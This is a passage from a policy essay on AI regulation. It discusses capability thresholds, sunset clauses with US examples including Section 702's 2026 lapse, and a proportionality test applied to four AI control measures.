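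The capability level that triggers a restriction has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the government needs eight months to prepare, the trigger must be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. Setting it that low will restrict some harmless models. Developers also have a reason to test half-heartedly if a high score brings restrictions, so somebody else should run or check the tests.

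Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the risk from an AI system depends on what it can reach, how independently it acts and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its capabilities. A model that can attack power stations is less dangerous once the stations have repaired their software, so the capability level that triggers a restriction should be able to rise as well as fall.

Other design features limit different mistakes. A statute that lists only a few dangers keeps officials from restricting political speech, and a fast court hearing can reverse a wrong order before it does harm. Publishing the reasons for an order lets outsiders find errors, and a judge can privately examine anything too dangerous to publish.

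Dividing authority also helps prevent unjustified restrictions, but it makes justified ones harder to impose. Suppose a testing body and a court must both agree before the government can block a model, and each makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the other. Only 1% of unjustified blocks would get through, but 19% of justified ones would fail. A system could reduce these failures by letting one body approve a brief emergency block and requiring both to agree to extend it.

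### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date, or sunset clause, means that a law's supporters must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it. An evenly split legislature would therefore let the law lapse, though it would have left a permanent law in place. There is little evidence about how this works in practice. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a shortage of empirical studies, and Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in a report on sunset clauses in emergency laws, describe serious research on them as rare.

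American states have the longest record with sunset laws, which they have used since the 1970s to make legislatures review government agencies. In Texas, each agency evaluates itself, independent staff then examine its performance, costs and necessity, and public hearings follow, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). Mercatus Center research found that in several states most of the laws and agencies under review survived, although legislators changed many of them. Legislators there have used expiry dates more to bargain over powers than to end them.

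Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of about 60 years of state data by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt. States that adopted sunset laws had output per person about 27% higher within ten years, but the gains tapered off after about five years and shrank when the study left out poorly matched states. Agency reviews alone are unlikely to explain so large an effect, and growth is a poor measure of whether a power was abused. The more useful finding is that expiry dates seem to work only when legislators might let a law lapse. Tennessee's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and Cicero Institute's *New Research* presents the state as the clearest success. Quandt works for Cicero, which campaigns for such reforms.

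A closer parallel to AI controls is Section 702, an American law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a warrant. The collection also includes messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that a failed House vote had left the law about to expire for the first time, and it expired on 12 June 2026.

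The deadline gave legislators influence. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support an extension until President Trump withdrew his choice of acting intelligence chief, a loyalist with no known national security experience. At the previous renewal, in 2024, Congress wrote into law the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI already had those procedures before Congress made them law, so the expiry date can't account for the whole drop.

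But the surveillance continued after the law lapsed, because a court had approved another year of collection in March. By one calculation, it can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes two senior Democrats pushing for renewal before the newly elected members took their seats. Because powers approved under a law can outlast it, an AI law with an expiry date should also end the orders and licences issued under it, except those needed to wind it down safely.

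Expiry dates can even increase the number of restrictions. Molloy and colleagues note in their report that expiry dates help controversial laws pass by reassuring critics that they can reopen the argument later. Suppose a permanent power has a 40% chance of passing and a temporary one has a 70% chance, and legislators renew the temporary one 80% of the time. The temporary power then has a 45% chance of still being in force after two renewal votes, which is higher than the permanent power's 40%. The chance falls to 36% after the third vote. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who studied temporary laws passed after the attacks of September 2001, acknowledged that such laws have a political "dark side" but recommended them as the normal choice in certain areas.

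Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* concludes that sunset clauses protect democracy only if they are well drafted and the review is substantive. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, suggests having inspectors inside government check whether a rule had the costs and benefits that officials predicted. Legislators could make this easier by writing predictions into an AI law from the start, such as how many dangerous models it should catch and how long its reviews should take. They could then compare the results with these predictions when they voted on renewal.

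### Applying the test to four AI measures

All four measures in the table have a legitimate aim, so the later steps decide between them.

| Measure | Suitability | Necessity | Balance | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Uncertain | Likely to pass | Likely to pass | Suitability |
| Power to block releases | Passes for developers within the law's reach | Depends on the drafting | Passes if mistakes are brief | Necessity |
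| National ban on open weights | Weak | Fails | Not reached | Necessity |
| Worldwide cap | Plausible while inspectors can count chips | Passes only if nothing milder would prevent extinction | Disputed | Balance |

A disclosure duty restricts freedom very little, so the main doubt is whether it achieves anything. California's law may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. A wider definition of an incident would make the law more effective, as would independent checks on what companies publish.

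Liability and disclosure are milder than a power to block releases, but neither would stop a developer willing to risk causing more damage than it could pay for. A blocking power can therefore be necessary if it covers only severe dangers found in testing and the government must soon prove its case to a judge. A power to refuse any model for any reason would not be necessary, because the narrower power would prevent the same catastrophes.

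The narrower power also makes a complete ban on open weights unnecessary. Officials could stop the few dangerous releases and leave researchers and small companies free to use the rest. An American ban is not even well suited to its aim, because the strongest open models of 2026 came from China and would stay online. A worldwide ban would be better suited but would still restrict many harmless models.

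A worldwide cap could pass the first three steps for someone who believes that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The balance then depends on the least reliable estimates, those of extinction and tyranny, and a plausible change in either can reverse the result. When the evidence is that uncertain, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Supporters of a cap would have to prove their case about the authority they want to create as well as the AI they want to stop. That would be easier if the cap began only after a capability test, ended unless legislatures renewed it, and gave inspectors no power to switch off other countries' chips.
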